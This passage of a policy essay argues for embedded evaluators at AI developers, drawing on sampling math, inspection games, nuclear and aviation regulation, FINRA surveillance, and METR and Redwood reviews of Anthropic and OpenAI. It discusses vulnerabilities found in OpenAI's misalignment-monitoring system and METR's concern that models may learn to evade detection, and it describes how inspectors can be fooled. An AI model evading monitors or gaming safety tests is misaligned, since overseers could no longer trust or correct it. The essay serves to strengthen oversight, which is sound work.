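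In May 2026, METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Those tests made this review a stronger check than the single interview in the first review, because they gave METR some evidence that Anthropic had not selected.

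The October review was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could examine the report's reasoning but could not tell whether the company had left out relevant evidence.

By contrast, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Access to the underlying data let METR do more than check whether the company's argument was consistent.

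Even this access had limits. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described its "pipeline of information" as "relatively narrow" and said Anthropic had denied a small number of its data requests. METR's understanding of what might slow down Anthropic's progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived, so it wasn't confident in its final view. Some of the uncertainty would have remained even if METR had seen every document. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure about it too.

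METR could therefore check far more in November 2026 than a year earlier. But the evidence a company hands over is not a random sample, however large it is, so nobody can use the rule of three to estimate what it leaves out. An embedded team could use the rule for some questions if it obtained complete lists of records and drew its own samples from them.

### Following suspicions and keeping some choices random

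Experienced inspectors mostly go where they expect trouble. How well this works depends on how good their suspicions are.

Suppose a training run produces 10,000 records, of which 100 are bad. The evaluator flags 1,000 records as suspicious, perhaps by searching for edits to test files. The flagged records include 60 of the bad ones, and the other 40 are among the 9,000 unflagged records. She has time to read 600 records, and we assume for simplicity that she recognises every bad one she reads.

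| How she chooses 600 records | Bad records she can expect to find | What she learns about the 9,000 ordinary-looking records |
|---|---|---|
| All from the suspicious pile | 36 | Nothing |
| All at random | 6 | An estimate of their fault rate, based on about 540 of them |
| 300 from the pile and 300 at random from the rest | 19 | An estimate based on 300 of them; if all 300 are clean, fewer than about 90 of the 9,000 are bad, with 95% confidence |

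If the inspector follows only her suspicions, she finds six times as many bad records as she would by sampling at random, but she can't tell whether the ordinary-looking records contain 40 more, 400 more or none. The mixed design finds about half as many bad records as following suspicions alone, but it gives her a 74% chance of finding at least one of the 40 that her suspicions missed.

Finding one problem outside the records an inspector considers suspicious could be more useful than finding ten more among them, because it would show her a kind of problem she hadn't known to look for. She could then change how she picks suspicious records. If a developer learns that inspectors always start with the largest training runs or with edits to test files, a team with something to hide can put it elsewhere. As long as inspectors choose some records at random, every record on the list has a chance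 of being selected.

Anthropic also selected by suspicion when it first searched its cybersecurity transcripts, covering only those in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. A random check of the rest would probably have missed the transcript that contained the fourth incident. But if the search had overlooked enough transcripts with internet access, the check might well have found others and shown that the company's list was incomplete.

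No formula gives the right mix of random and suspicion-based selection for every case. A new team should probably choose a large share of what it inspects at random, because it does not yet know what trouble looks like at that company. It can rely more on suspicion as it learns, provided the random share stays large enough to check whether its suspicions still point to real problems.

### Inspection as a game

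A developer that intends to break a rule can adapt to the inspector's plan, and the inspector can plan for this. Game theorists call such contests inspection games. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an early example in 1962, with arms control in mind. In his game, the inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has opportunities to cheat, and has to decide when to use them.

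A simple example shows why an inspector shouldn't use all her visits at once. Suppose a developer can break a rule in either of two weeks, and the inspector can make one visit. The developer gains 1 if it breaks the rule and escapes, loses 1 if she catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. It can see whether she has already visited. If she always visited in the first week, the developer would wait and break the rule in the second.

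The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first week with a probability of one-third and otherwise save the visit for the second. A developer that cheats in the first week then escapes two-thirds of the time, so it gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. A developer that waits gains 1 if she has already used her visit, which happens one-third of the time. If she hasn't, it knows she is coming and complies. Waiting therefore also gains 1/3 on average, so the developer has no reason to prefer either week.

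The plan limits the developer's gain from cheating but does not remove it. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by committing to a plan and announcing it, because the other side may then decide that it is better off complying. *Inspection Games* (2002), a handbook chapter by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, surveys this work, including cases in which an inspection can miss a violation.

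Sensitivity makes a great difference to whether compliance pays. Suppose a violation brings a developer a gain of 10 if nobody discovers it and a loss of 40 if evaluators do. Compliance brings 0. If evaluators inspect a random share *q* of the developer's actions and recognise a violation with probability *s*, they catch a violation with probability *qs*. The developer's average result from a violation is then

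10 × (1 − *qs*) − 40 × *qs* = 10 − 50*qs*.

The incentive to break the rule disappears when *qs* reaches 0.2. With perfect sensitivity, evaluators need to inspect only 20% of actions. With a sensitivity of 0.25, they need to inspect 80%. With a sensitivity of 0.15, no inspection rate is high enough, because a developer would still gain 2.5 on average by breaking the rule even if they inspected everything.

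A larger loss on discovery can make up for weak inspection. At a sensitivity of 0.15, evaluators who inspected everything would deter the developer if it lost about 57 on discovery instead of 40. The imaginary six-person team that reviews 10% of changes would need a loss of 90, nine times the gain, even if it caught every violation in the changes it reviewed. If it missed half of those violations, it would need a loss of 190.

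The result holds only if the developer knows roughly how often evaluators inspect and how good they are, cares only about the average outcome, and reliably suffers the loss when a violation is discovered. The gain also has to stay at 10. If a race between companies raised the gain to 100 and the loss remained at 40, evaluators would have to catch 71% of violations to deter them.

The calculation also treats the developer as one person. In a real company, the team that skips a safety test may get the credit for finishing early, while the company faces the consequences if someone finds out. A penalty that would deter the chief executive may therefore have little effect on the team.

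Deterrence matters less for accidents. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. The threat of inspection may make a company more careful, but it can't deter staff from an error they don't know they are making, so someone has to find the error.

### When surprise helps

Maschler's point about commitment suggests that an embedded team should publish how much it will inspect but keep its particular choices secret, including the dates of any visits. A developer that knows the date can schedule a 10-day violation around the visit, which reduces the chance of an overlap from 11% to zero.

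Surprise helps most when the company could use advance notice to change what the inspector will see. For example, a team that had loosened a monitoring filter could tighten it again the night before the inspection. Surprise matters much less for a training run if the evaluators draw at random from a list of records that the company has already finalized, so in that case they could give a week's notice.

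Advance notice can help when the problem is an honest mistake. Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts because they knew METR was expecting material and had to collect it. A surprise request for a few transcripts from the original list would not have uncovered the fourth incident. But advance notice would also have given a dishonest company time to remove the evidence. An embedded team could therefore announce some requests, so that staff check their own records, and make others without warning.

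## From knowing about a change to reviewing it

After an evaluator hears about a change, she still has to pick it out from other changes, examine the evidence, work out what it means, and get the company to respond while a response still helps. Regulators overseeing a Californian nuclear plant and regulators certifying an airliner each knew about a change for years but missed what was wrong with it.

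### The stages between a change and its correction

The altered grader illustrates the whole process. An engineer makes the change, and version-control software, which keeps every past state of the code, records it. The evaluator notices the change at the Tuesday meeting, selects it for review, examines the evidence and, if all goes well, understands the loophole. Someone at the company then has to repair the grader or stop the run.

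A flawed change can escape correction at any stage. The loosened monitoring filter never came up at the meeting. Someone might let an agent use the internet by ticking a box on a settings page, which leaves no trace in the code. An evaluator can read a change line by line and still miss the problem. And companies sometimes acknowledge a flaw but leave it in place.

Suppose a team of evaluators knows about 80% of changes, reviews 5% of those, and would recognise the flaw in half of the flawed changes it reviews. Its chance of catching a given flawed change is

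0.80 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%.

This assumes that a flawed change is no more likely than any other to be reviewed. If the team chooses well enough to make that five times as likely, it reviews 25% of the flawed changes it knows about, and its chance rises to 10%. The table follows 1,000 flawed changes through both cases and adds a last stage, in which the company corrects half of the flaws in time.

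| Stage | Chosen without regard to risk | Flawed changes five times likelier to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Known to the evaluators | 800 | 800 |
| Reviewed | 40 | 200 |
| Recognised as flawed | 20 | 100 |
| Corrected in time | 10 | 50 |

Improving some stages helps much more than improving others. If the team in the first column learned of every change, its chance of catching a flawed one would rise only from 2% to 2.5%. The chance would rise to 4% if the team instead recognised every flaw in the changes it reviewed, and to 8% if it reviewed four times as many changes. Working in the developer's building mainly helps the team learn of changes, which is where it has the least left to gain. It may also help the team choose which changes to review, which would be more useful.

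### Why a longer stay does not clear the backlog

Suppose a developer makes 200 consequential changes a week (the developer in the earlier examples made that many in a month) and a team can review 20 of them, or 10%. After a year, the developer has made 10,400 changes and the team has reviewed 1,040. Coverage is still 10%, but the backlog has grown to 9,360 changes, which would take the team nine years to review even if the developer made no more.

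The team also has to decide whether to review the oldest or the newest changes first. If it starts with the oldest, it will spend week 50 on changes from week 5, and the models they affected may already be in use. It would do better to review current changes and skip the old ones, as long as it records which ones it skipped.

If a nuclear plant had 200 things worth examining and none of them changed, a team that examined 20 a week would finish in ten weeks. An embedded team at an AI developer will get faster with experience and probably better at choosing what to examine. But its coverage will rise only if it speeds up more than the developer does, and AI has begun to speed up developers' work, as Amodei warned.

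### The nuclear rule on changes

Nuclear plants do change, though, and the regulator could not approve every new valve. The United States addressed this in 1962 with a rule, 10 CFR 50.59, that separates changes that need approval beforehand from those that don't.

The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires a company to get an amendment to its licence before it makes certain changes. One group consists of changes that affect the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence. For the rest, the company applies eight criteria, using the safety report that describes how the plant works and why it is safe. It needs approval if a change would do any of the following:

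- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the report covers, or in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important equipment (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

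The company itself decides whether a change meets any of these criteria. It first screens the change to see whether the criteria need to be applied. If they do, it writes an evaluation, and if it concludes that no amendment is needed, it makes the change. At least every two years, it sends the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation. Companies carry out about 475 screenings and five evaluations a year for each reactor, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). At that rate, a site with two reactors would carry out about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in three years.

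Inspectors check a sample. Under the procedure in force in 2009, they examined 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screened-out changes at each site every three years. At a typical two-reactor site, that was 20% to 40% of the evaluations but less than 1% of the screenings. The imbalance matters because a dangerous change that the company wrongly screens out never gets an evaluation.

The NRC has since lowered the minimum and then removed it. In 2016 it required at least 18 evaluations, screenings or similar decisions per inspection. From July 2025, under *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)*, inspectors had to examine between 7 and 19 every four years. *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), which replaced that procedure on 1 July 2026, sets no number and allows about five hours for each decision that inspectors choose to examine. Three of its five example plans include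 a single screening or evaluation, which takes 5 of the plan's 175 hours, and the other two list none. As issued, the procedure calls for one inspection at each site every three years.

### San Onofre

The replacement of the steam generators at the San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California shows what can happen when a change is selected for review. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger that uses the reactor's heat to make steam. Its thousands of thin tubes also help keep radioactive material from escaping. In June 2006, the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, told the NRC that it would replace the generators in both reactors under the 50.59 rule, without a licence amendment. Each new generator would have 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weigh almost 24 tons more.

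The NRC knew about the change more than three years before the work began. In August 2009, a team of three from its regional office carried out the periodic inspection of changes and selected 35 items to review, including the paperwork for the first reactor's generators. Only one inspector had that paperwork as his main assignment. He had joined the NRC straight from college, and this was roughly his second inspection of the kind. He told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that he had spent two or three days on the package, that the team had gone through it line by line, and that he had asked the company's engineers for supporting evidence.

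The team found nothing significant. The company began installing the generators that month, September 2009, and finished with the second reactor in February 2011. In January 2012 a tube in the second reactor leaked. Inspections then revealed unexpected wear in both reactors, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. The company never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that it was closing them permanently.

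The inspector general's staff later compared the package with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the company's screening had not listed. Two NRC experts reviewed the package at the staff's request, and both thought the 2009 inspection should have caught at least some of the problems, such as unsupported general claims of improvement. One added that the inspection did not allow enough hours for a good review of such a document. Another experienced inspector thought the company should have screened at least 15 of the 41 computer codes in the relevant chapter.

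It is less clear whether a better review would have saved the plant. One senior manager said the inspection was meant to check whether the company had applied the rule correctly, not to find design flaws, and an expert pointed out that faulty paperwork doesn't show that a design is faulty. The NRC never settled whether the company had needed an amendment. But the region's former administrator called the generators "unlicensable". He thought the specialists who review amendments would have questioned a design that allowed steam to make up 95% of the steam-and-water mixture when no other plant exceeded 90%. He said this in hindsight, but the comparison with other plants was available in 2009.

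The case is better evidence that the word "reviewed" can hide a failure to understand a change. In the terms used above, the change was known, selected and examined but not understood, and anyone counting reviews would have recorded a success.

The NRC was also receiving written notices that few people read. Plants must regularly send updates to their safety reports, and project managers were supposed to review each one within 90 days. The inspector general looked at the 21 latest updates in two branches of the agency and found that managers had reviewed 5 on time and taken more than a year to review another 9. Project managers were also supposed to take account of the changes that companies reported under the 50.59 rule. The inspector general interviewed two managers about this. One thought another group did it, and the other thought regional inspectors used the information for something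 else.

NRC staff examined these problems in their own review of the case, which led to 17 actions. The actions were partly meant to give better assurance that plants were complying with the rule (NRC, 2015). The required number of samples has recently fallen, which suggests that the agency now gives this assurance less weight.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The nuclear regulator had the right document at San Onofre, but in the 737 MAX case, important parts of the aviation regulator had an out-of-date description.

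The new aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling when the nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing added flight control software called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing presented MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a modification of an existing system with limited use, and the FAA did not make it a priority.

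In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The system could now activate without the strong forces of a sharp manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger it repeatedly in ordinary flight.

In a timeline of the certification published in June 2020, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the expansion of MCAS. Key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents that described the change in detail. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities had similarly found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, so hardly anyone could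 see what the whole system would do.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft asked the FAA's training group whether the company could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group, which knew only about the earlier version of MCAS, agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

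Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people. FAA engineers did not examine the software in detail until after the first crash.

So there is no single answer to whether the regulator knew, because the people who had flown with the new version were not the ones who could judge its consequences for training. An embedded team should count a change as known only if someone able to judge it knows about the current version. Otherwise even a team of six could have the same problem. One member might hear that agents are getting permission to install software, and another that a monitoring filter has been loosened. Each change might look minor to the person who heard about it, and only someone who knew about both would worry.

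The FAA could refuse certification, and Boeing had to submit its evidence through a formal process. The main failure was that this evidence was not updated after the design changed. The comparison with AI developers is limited because their systems change far more often than an aircraft does and the embedded teams have no similar process.

### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI in 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the company's internal system for monitoring its models for misaligned behaviour. CNA reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities.

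The evaluators' findings cover the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. They knew this but did not assess the expanded version. That was reasonable, because two people with three weeks could hardly have reached firm conclusions about a system that kept changing, and with a fixed date, readers know exactly which version the conclusions apply to.

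METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, three months after the cut-off, so its conclusions were already becoming outdated. How much of the system had changed by then is not public. But if OpenAI had replaced 5% of the code each week, only about half of what the evaluators examined would still have been in place. A finding that part of the system worked well would have needed rechecking by then.

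OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. There is no particular reason to doubt the company, but each fix is itself a change, and it may block only the exact attack in the report or open a gap somewhere else. The fixes are therefore changes that the evaluators knew about but had not reviewed. Reviewing them would take unusually little work, since the two researchers already knew how to carry out the attacks. They could repeat each attack, try variations, and read the new code.

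Counting alarms would be a poor substitute for that work. If monitors flag fewer incidents after a change, the models may be behaving better, or they may have become harder to catch. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thought a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, and that doing so would take deep access to internal systems. An embedded team, unlike an outside tester, could look at what training had rewarded between the versions before and after the change.

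OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood had been free to disclose that a company had removed something. This time they could not do so independently, though they expected more transparency in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they explained that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full picture. That is defensible for a first trial, but readers cannot tell whether METR and Redwood examined a missing subject and found it sound, never reached it, or left it out at OpenAI's request.

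### When silence passes for approval

The earlier figures suggest that it would be a mistake to take comfort from hearing that outside evaluators work inside a company and have not objected to its latest training run, though people who hear this will probably feel somewhat reassured.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed. The evaluators catch 2% of the flawed ones, as in the first illustration, and never raise a false alarm. They object to 2 changes and not to the other 998, of which 98 are flawed. A change they didn't object to therefore has a 9.8% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% for all changes. If they choose well and catch 10% of the flawed changes, that chance falls to 9.1%.

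A completed review gives much more assurance. If the evaluators had reviewed all 1,000 changes and recognised half of the flaws, 950 changes would have passed, including 50 flawed ones, so a change that passed would have a 5.3% chance of being flawed. Outsiders can't take this difference into account unless the evaluators state which changes they reviewed.

At San Onofre, NRC practice made it easy to confuse knowing about a change with reviewing it. The agency leaves positive findings out of its baseline inspection reports because it has no objective criteria for them. In the 2009 inspection, an inexperienced inspector looked briefly at the steam generator package. The report listed the package by its number and recorded no significant findings, without explaining what the inspector had checked. Four months later, the NRC relied partly on that result when it reported no significant findings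 on part of the generators' design and planning.

An approval can also remain in place after the approved design has changed. In the case of the 737 MAX, the training group did give an explicit answer, but it was about a version of MCAS that Boeing was replacing.

AI developers have reasons to let outsiders assume that evaluators who knew about a change also reviewed it. A company preparing to sell shares can say truthfully that independent evaluators attended its safety meetings and raised no concerns. Its engineers may relax a little if they believe someone else is checking. The evaluators may find it awkward to object in March to a change they heard about in January, because people will first ask why they didn't speak up then.

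A year without reports from an embedded team would be good news if the team had examined most of the important changes and had promised to report serious problems. No embedded team is near that position yet. An agreement could at least state that attending a meeting does not count as review. Such a statement would be easy to add, but people forget disclaimers, so recording the status of each change would be more useful.

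### Registers and criteria for mandatory review

A change register is a dated list of the changes that could affect risk, with a description of each, the person responsible, and the evidence behind it. With a register, evaluators would know about a larger share of changes and could sample from them at random. AI developers could produce much of it automatically, because version-control software already records edits to code. They would have to add decisions that the software doesn't record, such as a new permission for an agent or a verbal instruction to ignore a type of alarm.

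NRC inspectors can ask for a similar list of every 50.59 screening and evaluation from the past four years. The NRC warned them that lists from companies don't necessarily show how complex a change is, and told them to look at a number of changes before choosing a sample. MCAS would have looked harmless on such a list because it would have appeared as a modification to a system that pilots already knew. Each entry should therefore name the safeguards and behaviours that the change could affect, and the company should reopen the entry if the change grows.

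Because a register doesn't determine which changes get reviewed, the developer and the evaluators could agree in advance on criteria for mandatory review. The nuclear rule is a useful model, but the inspector who had reviewed the San Onofre package complained that its phrase "more than a minimal increase" was too vague and wanted a specific value. Without an agreed measure of AI risk, a busy team would be free to interpret the phrase as it liked.

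Plain categories would work better. Evaluators could insist on reviewing any change that switches off or weakens a safeguard, gives agents access to a new system, or alters how a very large training run scores behaviour. They should also review changes to the tests the company uses to show that a model is safe. This last category corresponds to the eighth nuclear criterion and may be the most valuable, because a company that can quietly replace a test can make an unsafe model look safe. San Onofre's former regional administrator similarly thought that the NRC should consider taking some design changes out of the 50.59 process, and that a change to a major component of the reactor's cooling system deserved a licence amendment.

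Mandatory categories will catch many harmless changes and miss some dangerous ones, and a team in a hurry might split a large change into several small ones that fall outside them. The company would also still do most of the sorting. Evaluators can check that sorting by examining a random sample of the changes the company classified as exempt. If they examine 300 and find none that belonged in a mandatory category, the error rate among exempt changes is probably below 1% by the rule of three, provided the evaluators would have recognised an error.

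### Making work wait

Even a mandatory review can come too late. One of the NRC experts told the inspector general that the work is typically finished or on its way to being finished by the time inspectors start looking. The other thought that if he had examined the San Onofre package in 2009, the company might still have had time to produce proper documentation before the installation.

A hold point prevents this. It is a stage at which work stops until a review has taken place. For example, a new grader could not go into a large training run until the evaluators had responded. Only a few changes can wait in this way, because the team has to keep up with them. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, changes arrive at random and the average time from submission to the end of a review is

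1/(*c* − *a*) weeks,

where *c* is the number of reviews the team can complete in a week and *a* is the number of changes submitted. A team that can complete 20 a week would take half a working day on average if 10 changes arrived, one day if 15 arrived, and a full week if 19 arrived. At 20 or more, the queue would grow without limit. So if the developer makes 200 changes a week, the criteria should send no more than about 15 of them to a hold point. The other 185 would go ahead without one.

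The company could reasonably object to the delay in some cases. If attackers have got into a system, the repair should go live at once and the review can follow. For other changes, a time limit would help. The evaluators might have two working days to respond, after which the team could proceed and the register would show the change as "unreviewed". The wording matters because "no objection" would make a missed deadline look like an approval.

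Hold points of this kind do not require giving inspectors a veto. A developer could write them into its own rules, promising to wait for the inspectors' response but not to follow it. They are still the hardest of these remedies to keep in place, because a company racing its competitors will often be tempted to waive them, and each waiver will seem reasonable at the time.

### Publishing what nobody reviewed

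Publishing counts would take much less work. Every month or quarter, an embedded team could publish how many changes it knew about and how many of those it had reviewed. METR's report on four companies' internal agents sets a helpful example. It gives the exact dates of its assessment and states that nobody removed information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The number of changes that nobody told the team about is harder to obtain, but the team can estimate it by comparing two lists. Suppose the register contains 150 changes, and the evaluators separately learn of 40 through conversations and their own reading of the code. If 30 of those 40 are on the register, the register seems to include about three-quarters of all changes, so the total is about 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200. The evaluators know of 160 of these, the 150 on the register and the 10 missing from it. This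 is the 80% in the first illustration. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate is sound only if changes missing from the register are as likely to come up in conversation as changes listed in it. A team that wants to hide a change will keep it out of both, so the true total may well be higher than the estimate, and the method measures careless omissions better than deliberate ones.

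If readers judge the evaluators by how many changes they review, the evaluators may also be tempted to choose easy ones, and San Onofre shows how little a completed review can mean. Without revealing trade secrets, the evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing separate figures for the mandatory categories, along with the hours they spent and the date of the version they examined.

The team in the first illustration might state that the developer made about 200 changes this month, and that the team knew about 160 of them and reviewed 8. With that on record, the company could hardly cite its evaluators' silence on the rest as approval.

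## Screening every record by software and a sample by people

Evaluators who have time to review only a few changes can still screen everything a developer records by using two-stage screening. A program reads every record and flags those that look suspicious. People then examine as many flagged records as they can, along with a random sample of the rest. Without software, a six-person team spending ten minutes on each record would need more than 14 years to read a million records.

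Anthropic's widened search for further break-ins began in a similar way, but Claude, not people, reviewed the transcripts that the first program picked out.

### How many bad records people would find

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 records, of which 100 are bad. The screen has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the bad records and misses 10. Its false alarm rate, the share of clean records that it flags by mistake, is 1%. With 999,900 clean records, that means 9,999 false alarms, so the evaluators receive

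90 + 9,999 = 10,089 flagged records.

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged records are bad, because clean records vastly outnumber bad ones. The screen is still very useful, since a flagged record is about 89 times as likely to be bad as one drawn at random from the full million.

If the evaluators read 2,000 flagged records chosen at random, they can expect to find about 18 bad ones (2,000 × 90/10,089). Without the screen, they would find an average of 0.2 in 2,000 random records. Both figures assume that they recognise every bad record they read.

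Many screens can also score how suspicious each record looks, so people can start with the highest scores. If the top 2,000 flagged records include 70 of the 90 bad ones, reading them would uncover almost four times as many bad records as reading 2,000 chosen at random. The table compares this with other ways of improving the screen.

| Screen | Records flagged | Bad records found by reading up to 2,000 |
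|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false alarms, flags read at random | 10,089 | 18 |
| The same, with sensitivity raised to 100% | 10,099 | 20 |
| The original screen, with flags ranked by score | 10,089 | 70 |
| The original screen, with false alarms cut to 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 |

If the software flagged every bad record, the readers would find only two more than in the original result, because they would still be working through thousands of false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they could read every flagged record and have time left over.

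The ranking may be wrong, so the evaluators should read some lower-ranked flags too. Suppose they read the top 1,600, which include 65 bad records, and 400 chosen at random from the other 8,489. They would find about 66 bad records instead of 70, but they would have a 70% chance of finding at least one that the screen had ranked too low.

The 10 missed records are much harder to find. They are among 989,911 unflagged records, so reading 3,000 of these gives only about a 3% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require reading about 256,000. Finding no bad records in a sample of 3,000 also wouldn't show that the screen works well. By the rule of three, as many as 990 bad records could remain unflagged, and a screen that caught 90 and missed 990 would have a sensitivity of only 8%.

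Reading the 3,000 sampled records is still worthwhile because it can reveal large failures of the screen. If the screen missed a kind of misbehaviour present in 1% of the unflagged records, the sample would almost certainly include some examples.

### How FINRA watches the stock market

American financial regulators have used this method for years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it processed an average of 884.9 billion market events (quotes, orders, trades and related steps) a day in 2025. Over the year, it referred 1,729 cases of possible misconduct to the SEC and other authorities, not all of which came from its automated surveillance.

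FINRA calls its screening programs "patterns". Some look for layering, in which a trader enters orders that she doesn't intend to carry out. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and push up the price, and she profits from the movement. In *Equity Market Surveillance Today and the Path Ahead*, Cook (2017), FINRA's chief executive, explained that when a pattern finds something suspicious, it raises an alert, which staff analyse. They may then send examiners to the firm, and FINRA can punish the firm or refer the case to another authority. Cook said that a new pattern often took months to develop and test, partly because staff had to reduce false alarms.

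The software has coped with a large increase in market data. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that daily market events rose from 315.4 billion in 2020 to 716.0 billion in 2024, while FINRA's yearly referrals for market abuse fell from 1,781 to 1,369. Referrals may have fallen because traders behaved better, staff had other priorities, or the software's patterns missed more abuse.

### Why standardised data matter

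Someone who manipulates the market can spread the activity over several exchanges, so that no single exchange sees enough of it to suspect manipulation. According to Cook, 74% of FINRA's cross-market alerts for shares in the second quarter of 2017 concerned a trader active on more than one market. Even a legitimate order can leave a complicated record. Cook cited one for about 9,000 shares that took more than 6,800 steps to complete.

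FINRA used to collect data from each exchange separately and convert it to a common structure before its programs could use it. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, the SEC found that the existing records were too poor to reconstruct the day's trading in full, so it required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades across the US stock and options markets. FINRA (2026) explained in a letter to the SEC that everyone who reports to the CAT uses defined formats, and that the system links the records of each order from its start to its execution. A program can then look for the same behaviour at every firm.

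AI developers' records are less uniform. Some of the information would fit into standard fields, such as the time, the model version, the tools used and the web addresses contacted. Simple rules could check those fields, and a shared format would let evaluators use the same checks at several companies. But much of a rollout is free text and code. A screen would often need another AI model to judge whether the first one tampered with a test.

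In FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), two of its staff said it had switched most of its surveillance for market manipulation from fixed rules to neural networks trained on examples. They said fixed rules were too rigid for fast-changing markets. People still reviewed everything the networks flagged.

### Keeping the logs complete and honest

Standard formats don't guarantee accurate records. Goldman Sachs paid a $1.45 million fine after coding errors led it to report 36.6 billion events inaccurately to the CAT, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs fined for failing to properly report billions of trades* (2025). The trading firm Citadel Securities misreported parts of about 42.2 billion events between June 2020 and August 2024. ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024) reports 33 types of error. A screen that relied on one of the faulty fields could have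 missed misconduct or raised false alarms.

Regulators can spot such errors more easily because several firms may handle the same order. When one broker passes an order to another, each has to report its part, so a missing report leaves a gap in the trail. But an AI developer is often the only one recording what its agents do, so evaluators would need to compare its logs with something else, such as the hours its chips ran. If the logged work accounted for only 80% of those hours, they could ask about the rest.

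The evaluators can also make it hard for the developer to alter a log after the fact. Each new entry can include a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints that follow no longer match. The developer could recalculate them all, so it should also send the latest fingerprint to the evaluators every day. They could then detect any later change to the entries that fingerprint covers. This method can't reveal an action that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

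How long the developer keeps its logs matters too. Anthropic found its fourth break-in about seven months after it happened, and might never have done so had it deleted transcripts after six months. But storage can be expensive. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the annual cost of running the CAT had grown to nearly $250 million before a series of cuts. In March 2026, the SEC (2026) allowed the CAT's operators to delete data more than three years old and relaxed their duty to reprocess records that arrive late. In November it proposed to take direct control of the system, while requiring firms to correct errors in the data they had already reported.

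### Who controls the screen

An inspected company that chooses what its screen looks for can make the screen miss things, deliberately or by accident. Brokers run their own surveillance as well as reporting to the CAT, and FINRA has fined some of them for doing it badly. InnReg's *FINRA Fines Broker-Dealers for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading*, a summary by a compliance consultancy, describes firms whose criteria were too narrow to catch manipulation over longer periods. Missing data and coding errors left some securities out of the surveillance. The firms also failed to review about 125,000 options trades that their systems had flagged.

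An embedded team should therefore be able to run its own searches on the original logs and set its own threshold for flagging a record. It can use the company's monitors, which may well be better than anything six people could build, as long as it can also see the records they didn't flag.

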